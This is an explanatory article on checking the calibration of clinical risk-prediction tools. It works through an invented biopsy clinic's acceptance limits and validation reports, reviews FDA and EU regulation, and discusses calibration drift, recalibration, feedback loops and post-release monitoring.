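A tool gives 100 patients an estimate just under 10%, so their doctors do not offer a biopsy. If 12 of them have cancer, the clinic misses 12 cancers and spares 88 patients a needless biopsy. If nine needless biopsies count as much as one missed cancer, the spared biopsies offset 9.8 of the missed cancers, and the net loss is 2.2. Suppose another 100 patients have estimates just over 10% and are given biopsies, but only 8 have cancer. The 92 needless biopsies count as much as 10.2 missed cancers, so after subtracting the 8 cancers found, the net loss is again 2.2. The clinic's tolerance therefore allows a cancer frequency of up to 12% just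 below the threshold and down to 8% just above it.

The same tolerance gives limits for the calibration intercept. If the true risk is 12% when the displayed risk is 10%, the intercept is 0.20, and if the true risk is 8%, the intercept is −0.25.

All the limits in this table are illustrative and apply only to the invented clinic.

| Part of the requirement | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Decision | Offer a biopsy if the risk estimate is 10% or higher |
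| Thresholds | 5% to 20%, because patients differ in how much they fear a missed cancer or a needless biopsy |
| Patients | Everyone who comes to the clinic with a suspicious finding during the test period, excluding anyone whose data helped to build or correct the tool |
| Overall calibration | Calibration intercept between −0.25 and 0.20 |
| Just below the threshold | At most 12% have cancer among patients with estimates from 5% to just under 10% |
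| Just above the threshold | At least 8% have cancer among patients with estimates from 10% to 15% |
| Subgroups | The same two limits for women, men, patients under 50 and patients aged 50 or over |
| Net benefit | Higher than biopsying everyone and biopsying no one at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 20% |
| Brier score | No more than 0.001 above the current tool's score on the same patients |
| Proof | The 95% confidence interval, not just the estimate, must meet each limit |

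The Brier limit includes a small margin because no test can prove that two scores are exactly equal. The margin is smaller than the 0.0017 that Model X's error added to its score.

### Two validation reports

The developers of two new tools, A and B, test them on the same 6,000 patients, of whom 870 have cancer. The clinic's current tool is the calibrated model that gives estimates of 4%, 15% and 40%. To keep the arithmetic easy to check, each new tool gives only five different estimates.

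| Estimate | Tool A: patients | Tool A: cancers | Tool B: patients | Tool B: cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,400 | 50 (2.1%) | 3,000 | 54 (1.8%) |
| 8% | 1,200 | 92 (7.7%) | 900 | 135 (15.0%) |
| 13% | 900 | 113 (12.6%) | 600 | 78 (13.0%) |
| 30% | 900 | 275 (30.6%) | 900 | 234 (26.0%) |
| 57% (A) or 65% (B) | 600 | 340 (56.7%) | 600 | 369 (61.5%) |

The developers report these results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

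| Measure | Limit | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | None | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| ECE | None | 0.003 | 0.021 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.25 to 0.20 | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Cancer frequency just below the threshold | At most 12% | 7.7% (6.2% to 9.2%) | 15.0% (12.7% to 17.3%) |
| Cancer frequency just above the threshold | At least 8% | 12.6% (10.4% to 14.7%) | 13.0% (10.3% to 15.7%) |
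| Net benefit at 10%, minus that of biopsying everyone | Above 0 | 0.040 (0.036 to 0.045) | 0.037 (0.032 to 0.042) |
| Brier score, minus the current tool's | At most 0.001 | −0.010 (−0.013 to −0.008) | −0.013 (−0.016 to −0.010) |

Both tools also have higher net benefit than the two simple policies at thresholds of 5% and 20%.

Tool B scores slightly better than tool A on the AUROC and the Brier score, and its estimates add up to exactly 870 cancers. That total is right only because B's errors cancel. B predicts 63 too few cancers among the patients at 8%, and a total of 63 too many among those at 2%, 30% and 65%.

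B fails just below the threshold. Of the 900 patients with an estimate of 8%, 135 have cancer, and their doctors would not offer them a biopsy. Offering all 900 a biopsy would find those 135 cancers but lead to 765 needless biopsies, which together do as much harm as missing 85 cancers. The error therefore loses a net benefit equal to finding 50 cancers.

B would still be a small improvement on the current tool, with a net benefit of 0.087 at the 10% threshold compared with 0.083. It leaves 69 more cancers without a biopsy but spares 831 people a needless one. The clinic should still send B back to its developer for correction and ask for a new test, because a correction could avoid most of the loss. If B gave those 900 patients their true risk of 15%, its net benefit would rise to 0.096, higher than A's 0.090.

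Tool A meets every limit for the patients as a whole, but the evidence for younger patients is incomplete. Of the 1,200 patients with an estimate of 8%, 150 are under 50, and 12 of those have cancer. That matches the predicted 8%, but the confidence interval runs from 3.7% to 12.3%, and its upper end is slightly over the limit. The interval is this wide because the test included too few younger patients, and the result does not suggest that A is wrong for them. The clinic could adopt A for patients aged 50 or over, provided that A meets all the limits in that group alone, and collect more data on younger patients.

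### Why the limits apply to confidence intervals

If the clinic compared only the observed frequency with the limit, a developer could benefit from running a small test. Suppose 14% of the patients just below a tool's threshold have cancer, so the tool should fail. In a test with 50 such patients, the 12% limit allows up to six cancers, and the tool would pass by chance 44% of the time. If the clinic required the whole confidence interval to be below 12%, the tool would pass about 2% of the time.

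Even a good tool needs a large test to pass reliably. If its estimates of 8% and 13% are correct, the developer needs about 480 patients in each band for a 90% chance of meeting that band's limit. If each band contains one patient in ten, the whole test needs about 4,800 patients.

The clinic also has to fix the limits, bands and subgroups before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise B's developer could propose that "just below the threshold" should mean every estimate under 10%. That group has 189 cancers among 3,900 patients, or 4.8%, so B would pass. B's developer also needs new patients to show that a correction works, because the first test revealed which estimates were wrong for these 6,000.

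### What the FDA asks for

The FDA issued the current version of *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January, replacing the 6 January version. The FDA describes the revision as a minor correction that deletes a reference to time-critical decision-making on two pages. The policy on risk estimates did not change.

In the 6 January version, the FDA had already dropped its 2022 position on risk scores, but it did not say that such software passes the legal test for exemption from device regulation. As Gonzalez and Newberger explain, the agency is only choosing not to enforce the rules against some of these tools and could reverse that choice. The FDA also made the change without asking for public comment.

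The FDA will leave some tools alone, including one that estimates the risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It still regulates 24-hour cardiovascular predictions and software that raises an alarm for sepsis or predicts hospital admission for heart failure from daily measurements. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA does not make clear how far ahead a tool must predict to escape review. Two law firms consider the change modest. Cooley writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* that it is not a "sea change", and Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

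The FDA recommends that developers who want their software to be exempt from device regulation describe their data and validation results, so that clinicians can judge how the tool might perform on their own patients. One FDA example is a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, trained on 100,000 cases. It remains a regulated device, partly because doctors cannot find out whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate. The guidance does not mention calibration.

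The FDA asks about calibration for at least one tool it has authorised, Allix5, which estimates five-year breast cancer risk from mammograms. It placed Allix5 in a class of devices that must meet special controls, which are requirements written for one type of device. According to Innolitics, these controls include clinically justified measures of discrimination and calibration, and evidence that predicted and observed risks agree across the range.

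The special controls for sepsis software are different. When the FDA (2024) authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours, it required:

- performance measures such as sensitivity, specificity and predictive values
- clinically justified performance goals
- separate data for training and testing
- results for subgroups and study sites
- evidence that any risk score is monotonic.

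Calibration is not on the list, although the software uses Platt scaling, according to Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*. Monotonicity is much weaker than calibration, since it concerns only whether the score moves consistently in one direction. A developer could divide every risk by five without affecting monotonicity.

A calibration limit would make little sense for some products. A sepsis tool from Bayesian Health, which the FDA cleared in April 2026, shows only a "Sepsis Risk High" flag. Innolitics reports that 11.7% of its flags were correct in a population where about 3% had sepsis. eCARTv5 gives hospital patients a score from 0 to 100 for their risk of deterioration, but the score reflects specificity, so 93 does not mean a 93% risk. Innolitics says the software also displays the observed odds of deterioration within 24 hours at each score. A hospital would need to check those odds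 rather than the score.

### European law and research checklists

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74*. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but the law sets no numerical threshold. A developer could apparently declare an AUROC and omit calibration, so a hospital that wants calibration figures should ask for them in its contract.

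These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by name. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

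The accuracy duty may also shrink. The Commission must decide by 2 August 2027 where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit the Act's requirements there. The CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* lists medical devices among the areas affected. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) advises companies not to delay because of the postponement, since the documentation and risk management take a long time to prepare.

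TRIPOD+AI is a checklist of what researchers should report in a study of a prediction model, including how they assessed calibration. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a companion tool with 34 questions for judging whether a study's results are trustworthy. One question is whether the researchers evaluated performance appropriately, with calibration, discrimination and net benefit given as examples. Others cover sample size, data leakage and whether researchers who balanced their training data recalibrated the model afterwards.

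PROBAST+AI assesses the quality of a study, not whether the model is good enough to use. Tool B's report could do well on it because the developer used a large, separate test set and reported the failure.

None of these laws, guidelines and checklists sets a numerical limit for calibration, which is reasonable because no single number would suit every tool. A regulator could still require each developer to state a limit in advance and justify it by the harm a wrong decision would cause. The FDA's demand for clinically justified performance goals comes closest to this.

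### Leaving the proof to developers and hospitals

FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". There is a reasonable case for that. Outsiders can easily test a simple risk formula with published inputs, and a lengthy review could delay a tool that is better than doctors' own estimates. A review before release cannot guarantee calibration at every hospital that later buys the tool.

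Critics point to sepsis software. MedTech Dive reported that when the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, hospitals were already using other sepsis tools without FDA review. One was a model from the electronic health records supplier Epic. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient who triggered its alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis during the rest of the hospital stay, so doctors would have to assess eight such patients to find one case. The researcher Karandeep Singh concluded that clinical software needs more regulatory oversight.

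The 12% figure alone is weak evidence of harm. It is close to the 11.7% for flags from the FDA-cleared sepsis tool, although the two figures count cases differently. If a missed case of sepsis is much worse than a needless assessment, eight assessments per case may be acceptable. The stronger complaint is that the model was less accurate than its developer claimed and that hospitals learned this only after they began using it.

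Whether developers can be trusted to check calibration without being required to depends partly on the field. In *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after major abdominal surgery, only 9 of 45 studies (20%) reported an explicit calibration analysis. *Externally validated clinical prediction models for estimating treatment outcomes*, which covers mental health, found that 11 of 28 studies (39%) reported both calibration and discrimination, while 16 reported only discrimination. In *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection*, a review of models for tears in the body's main artery, 72.5% of studies assessed calibration. In *Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults*, 20 of 24 studies (83%) did.

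Some calibration checks were poor. *Risk prediction models for central venous catheter-related complications in children* reviewed 15 studies and found that only seven had drawn a calibration curve. In some of the others, researchers had accepted a model because it passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. Reviewers can overlook calibration too. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* cites eight earlier reviews that did not mention it.

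These reviews cover published research models, most of which never reach a clinic, so they are only indirect evidence about commercial tools. They do suggest that many developers will not check calibration unless a regulator, journal or buyer insists.

A hospital that buys a tool without such evidence could test it on its own patients, but it may have too few of them. A clinic that sees 1,000 patients a year with a suspicious finding would need nearly five years to see the 4,800 patients in the example. Larger hospitals, or several small ones pooling their records, could do it much faster.

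## Checking calibration after release

Tool A stayed within its limits for the 6,000 patients in its validation test. The clinic will use it on later patients, and other hospitals may buy it for patients who differ from the clinic's. Its estimates can become wrong even if nobody changes the software.

### Why calibration does not travel

Ordinary changes can make a model lose calibration after release. Family doctors may start referring milder cases, which lowers the prevalence, or the patients may be older than before. A laboratory may buy an analyser that reads slightly higher, coders may adopt a wider definition of sepsis, or doctors may start using a drug that prevents the predicted event.

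A model used in a new setting often still ranks patients well by risk even when its probabilities are no longer accurate. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* describes a random forest for predicting which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. In patients from another location its AUROC was close to 0.90, but its calibration slope was 0.304 and only 61 events occurred for every 100 it predicted.

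Good average calibration can also hide differences between places. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets* reports a test of a deep vein thrombosis model in 12 studies with 10,014 patients, 1,897 of whom had a clot. The ratio of expected to observed clots was 1.02, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.32. With that many clots, chance alone would give an interval of about 4% on either side of the ratio, so most of the width comes from differences between the studies.

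Small hospitals can look miscalibrated by chance. In *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction*, the AUROC and slope were consistent across hospitals but average calibration was not, mainly because of one hospital with few patients.

### Drift within the same hospitals

For *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models of kidney injury acquired in hospital, using 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven kept their discrimination but came to overestimate risk. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (2017), which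 also covers deaths within 30 days of admission, linked the overestimates to falling event rates. In the mortality models, though, one form of penalised regression drifted about as little as the random forest.

Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* that the standard heart surgery scores tend to overestimate the risk of dying for today's low-risk patients, because surgery has become safer. The US surgeons' society periodically re-estimates its models for this reason.

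In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI tools in one large Russian healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

| Tool | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
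| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: 30-day outcomes from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In the first six months, the AUROC of the intensive care and sepsis tools fell by only 0.01, while their calibration slopes fell by 0.13. A hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the loss of calibration late. The scan tool was an exception because its ranking also worsened early.

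In all four tools, the calibration slope was more closely associated with missing inputs, such as laboratory results that had not arrived, than with changes in patients' demographics. The intercepts also became negative, meaning that the tools overestimated risk. Staff acted on the intensive care and sepsis warnings, so successful treatment could explain part of the overestimation. An observational study of four tools cannot separate the effect of treatment from errors in the tools.

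Calibration drift does not always change decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that the calibration of delirium and sepsis models shifted, but decision curve analysis showed no loss of clinical usefulness.

### The malnutrition model at Mount Sinai

MUST-Plus is a random forest that estimates each day how likely a hospital patient is to be malnourished, so that staff can refer high-risk patients to a dietitian. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, Liou, Scott and colleagues (2024) compared its estimates with dietitians' assessments at five hospitals in New York's Mount Sinai system. They fitted corrections to the estimates using data from about 49,600 patients admitted in 2021 and 2022, then tested the corrections on 17,278 patients admitted in the first nine months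 of 2023.

The AUROC was 0.81, but the calibration intercept was −1.17 and the slope was 1.37. The second column of the table shows each group's true risk when the displayed risk is 50%, calculated from the group's intercept.

| Patients | True risk at a displayed 50% | Average error before correction | Average error after logistic recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24% | 19 points | 1 point |
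| Women | 18% | 24 points | 1 point |
| Men | 29% | 15 points | 2 points |
| Black patients | 26% | 17 points | 1 point |
| White patients | 24% | 20 points | 2 points |

The difference between Black and White patients was statistically significant but small, while the difference between women and men was large. An intercept-only update reduced the average error for all patients to 4 points but left errors of up to 22 points, because the slope was also wrong.

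The researchers appear to have fitted a separate correction for each sex. After the intercept-only update, the two intercepts were almost equal, at 0.40 and 0.39, whereas one shared correction would have preserved most of the gap between them. A hospital that wanted the same result would have to show different risks for a woman and a man with the same raw score.

Recalibration also reduced sensitivity from 0.75 to 0.35 (0.27 in women) and raised specificity from 0.74 to 0.93, because it lowered the scores but evidently not the cutoff. Among the 2023 patients, 4,005 of whom were malnourished, the tool would have flagged about 1,600 fewer malnourished patients and 2,500 fewer others. That trade is worthwhile only if the decision threshold is above about 39%, which seems far too high for a dietitian visit. Liou and colleagues expect a lower cutoff to restore sensitivity. A hospital that recalibrates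 a tool must therefore reset its cutoff on the same day.

After recalibration, no error on the calibration curve exceeded about 3 percentage points. At a prevalence of 23%, a model with errors that small would have an ordinary Brier score below 0.18, but the reported score was 0.21, down from 0.26 before recalibration. The reported scores are therefore not evidence of whether recalibration helped.

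### Finding the cause before correcting

Liou and colleagues suggest that the patients or the predictors had changed since MUST-Plus was built, but did not establish which. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to correcting a model without first looking for the cause of its miscalibration. They criticize, for example, the 2019 advice from Van Calster and colleagues to consider updating a model whose estimates are poor at validation.

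Their main example is a model of cancer recurrence built in Hospital A. The model is miscalibrated in Hospital B because its pathologists examine tumours differently, so B recalibrates it. If B's methods are unusual, the new version will be worse than the original almost everywhere else. If B is about to adopt A's methods, the new version will soon be worse in B too. If both methods are common, each hospital should choose the version that matches its pathologists' methods.

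In the first case, the correction still suits B's own patients, so the harm is to other hospitals that adopt B's version. The argument is therefore strongest against publishing a recalibrated model as an improvement for everyone.

Swaminathan and colleagues also collect real cases in which researchers looked for the cause. The consequences of recalibrating differ between them.

| Cause | Example | Effect of recalibrating |
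|---|---|---|
| Different underlying risk | A model of irregular heartbeat from the general community underestimated risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital | Helps, and the correction should suit similar hospitals |
| More preventive treatment | A model from 1989–2005 data overestimated heart and metabolic disease after statins became more common | Helps predict risk under current care, but misleads a doctor deciding whether to start a statin |
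| A more thorough test | Urologists moved from 6 to 12 biopsy samples and found more prostate cancer | Helps wherever 12 samples are standard |
| A predictor recorded differently | Trials record any family history of prostate cancer, but clinics tend to record only striking cases | Corrects the average but leaves men with a family history with the wrong estimate |
| A different predictor–outcome relationship | Dementia models from younger people were too low at low risks and too high at high ones | A new intercept did not fix it |
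| A different outcome definition | Two studies defined cardiovascular disease differently | Hides the fact that the number now describes another event |

Missing inputs are the clearest example of a fault that recalibration can hide. Suppose a software update stops a blood result from reaching a tool, which treats the missing value as normal. The tool gives 1,000 patients a 6% risk. For 500 of them the data are complete and the estimate is right, but the other 500 have a true risk of 12%. Together they have 90 events, or 9%, so recalibration raises all 1,000 estimates to 9%. The calibration plot is then perfect, but at a 10% threshold doctors still do not act on the 500 patients at 12%. Repairing the data feed would give both groups correct estimates.

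Investigating miscalibration takes time and expertise, and patients receive inaccurate risk estimates in the meantime. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* provides evidence for routine updating. Every strategy it tested had a better Brier score than never updating, although the improvement was not significant for refitting the whole model on new data alone. Updating only the intercept did as well as or better than more complex strategies.

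Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, automated monitoring and recalibration for three models of complications after surgery, using 1.74 million VA operations. When an alarm detected worsening calibration, the system used a test to choose the smallest sufficient correction, if any was needed. Over ten years it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. Calibration stabilised, but some updates helped men more than women, who had 9% of the operations. The readmission model's sensitivity also fell below its starting level.

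Swaminathan and colleagues do not oppose recalibration, and they accept that even a partial understanding of the cause is useful. A sensible compromise is to check the data feed, the outcome definition and recent changes in treatment before applying any correction. These checks may take days rather than months.

### When the warnings work

Changes in treatment need special care because the tool may have caused them. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which keep the patient's blood pressure up, so the warning looks like a false alarm.

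Suppose a tool correctly estimates a 30% risk of septic shock for 200 patients and a 5% risk for 800 others. Doctors treat everyone with an estimated risk of 20% or more, and treatment halves the risk. After release, the hospital recalibrates the tool to the new outcomes.

| | Before release | After release | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the 200 high-risk patients | 30% | 30% | 15% |
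| Patients treated | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Cases of shock among the 200 | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Cases of shock among the other 800 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.72 |

When the tool prevents 30 cases, its O:E ratio and AUROC both get worse. Recalibration lowers the high-risk estimates below the treatment threshold, so doctors stop treating those patients and the 30 cases are no longer prevented. The next recalibration would raise the estimates again.

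The 800 untreated patients provide a clue, because their estimates are still accurate. But in practice doctors choose whom to treat, so untreated patients may differ from treated ones in ways the tool does not record. A cluster-randomised trial avoids this problem by showing the tool's estimates in half the wards and running it silently in the others. Outcomes in the silent wards show whether a 30% estimate is still accurate, and the difference in cases between the two groups shows how many the tool prevents. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

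The alternative is a model that predicts risk under a stated treatment. It would estimate these patients' risk at 30% without treatment and 15% with it, and a doctor could use both figures. Such models need data from randomised trials, or observational data that record everything that influenced the doctors' choices.

### Accurate models that do harm

Feedback can also make a bad policy look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre starts treating only the patients whose predicted survival is longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

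As an invented example, suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing tumours. Six-month survival is 60% for slow-growing tumours with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours it is 40% with radiotherapy and 20% without. The new policy of withholding radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours causes 20 additional deaths within six months. The model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because survival now differs more between the two groups, so a centre that monitored only discrimination would think the model had improved.

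A calibration plot would show that patients with a predicted survival of 40% now survive only 20% of the time. Automatic recalibration would then lower their estimate to 20%, which would appear to justify withholding treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues give a similar example in which a model predicts 9% survival for some transplant patients with lung failure. Doctors deny these patients an artificial lung, the patients die, and the retrained model predicts 0%.

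van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the new policy has not changed any patient's outcome. Either the same patients received the treatment as before, or the treatment made no difference to those whose care changed. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one and then followed a fixed threshold. It also concerns treatments that affect the predicted event. A biopsy does not change whether a woman's tumour is malignant, so a tool that estimates the risk of an existing cancer can be both useful and calibrated throughout.

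### A monitoring routine

The hypothetical biopsy clinic sees 1,000 patients a year, of whom 145 have cancer. It could monitor tool A like this.

| When | What to check | What triggers an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | Missing or late inputs, the average estimate, and the share of patients at or above 10% | A jump outside the usual weekly variation |
| Every quarter | O:E ratio and calibration intercept for the latest 12 months with complete outcomes | An intercept outside the acceptance limits of −0.25 and 0.20 |
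| Every year, or after 200 cancers if that takes longer | Calibration plot, subgroups and net benefit | A cancer frequency near the threshold, or a net benefit, outside the acceptance limits |
| After a change in software, laboratory method, coding or guidelines | The same checks, before and after the change | Any shift that could move patients across the threshold |

The weekly checks are useful because they don't require outcomes, which arrive late. Kopanitsa found delays of one to three days for transfers to intensive care and two to eight weeks for outpatient diagnoses. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a method that estimates calibration from patterns in new patients' data alone. This method could miss a change that affects patients' outcomes but not the model's inputs, such as a better drug.

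In the biopsy clinic, patients below the threshold don't get a biopsy, so any cancers they have are found only later. The clinic has to follow these patients, perhaps for a year. Otherwise it will count few cancers among patients with estimates below 10%, even if the tool badly underestimates their risk.

The 12-month window is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. A perfectly calibrated tool would cross one of the intercept limits by chance almost 30% of the time with one quarter's data, but about 4% of the time with a year's data. However, a sudden error of 0.4 in the intercept would take about six months to push the yearly figure past 0.20. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the same trade-off for a covid-19 model, whose developers chose a window of the latest 2,000 patients.

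Running statistics can detect miscalibration sooner. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) adapts the cumulative sum chart from factory quality control, which signals when small deviations add up. The test in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) needs only four running totals for each risk group and restarts every month or quarter. It detected a calibration slope of 0.8 in 99% of simulations after 2,000 patients, the number the clinic sees in two years.

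Repeated tests also produce false alarms. A clinic that ran a test at the 5% level every month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents a monitor that controls false alarms no matter how long it runs. This makes it slower to detect changes, and it needs an average of 1,919 observations to detect a weak, partial drift.

#### Withdrawing the number

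The clinic should hide the estimate immediately if an input is broken or the supplier has installed an untested version, since it doesn't need to count outcomes in either case. Davis and colleagues report that early in the covid-19 pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% and staff temporarily disabled it.

The response to drift in outcomes should depend on its direction. If more patients have the event than the tool predicts, either the estimates are too low or the care that follows them is doing harm. The clinic should withdraw the estimate once the whole confidence interval is beyond the limit, and sooner if the error is near the threshold. If fewer patients have the event than predicted, treatment may be preventing events, and withdrawing the tool could bring them back. The clinic should first check how often doctors acted on the estimate and whether it is still accurate for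 patients they did not treat.

The software can stay in use after its risk estimates are withdrawn. If it still ranks patients reliably, staff can use the ranking to decide whom to see first, while doctors return to the previous tool or guideline for decisions that depend on a risk threshold.

### Recurring local checks or one external validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that hospitals should test a model on their own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly. Researchers often choose external datasets because they are available, and success on one or two of them does not show that a model will work elsewhere or in a later year. Before release, a hospital can run the model in silent mode, recording its estimates without showing them to doctors. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023)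 reach a similar conclusion in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

Swaminathan and colleagues reply that local testing at every hospital is not feasible. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds. A unit with 250 patients a year and a 10% sepsis rate would need four years to see 100 cases. They also argue that miscalibration rarely has local causes. For example, a switch from 6 to 12 biopsy samples affects every hospital that makes it, so one good study can serve them all. Nigam Shah of Stanford is an author of both papers, which suggests that their positions are closer than the titles imply.

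External validation can also measure the model's errors before the tool has altered any outcomes, provided doctors at the test hospitals have not seen the estimates. Once a hospital uses the tool, every later check mixes the model's errors with the effects of treatment. *From bedside to bench* likewise calls for repeated validation but warns that it is harder after release.

*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* argues that the right balance depends on where developers intend a tool to be used. A hospital that builds a model for itself can rely on data from its own later patients and a silent trial. A company that sells to hundreds of hospitals should first test the tool in several of them, including small ones. Each buyer could then run it silently for long enough to catch large errors, such as a missing laboratory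 feed or a doubled average risk estimate, and send its outcomes to a shared registry large enough to detect smaller errors.
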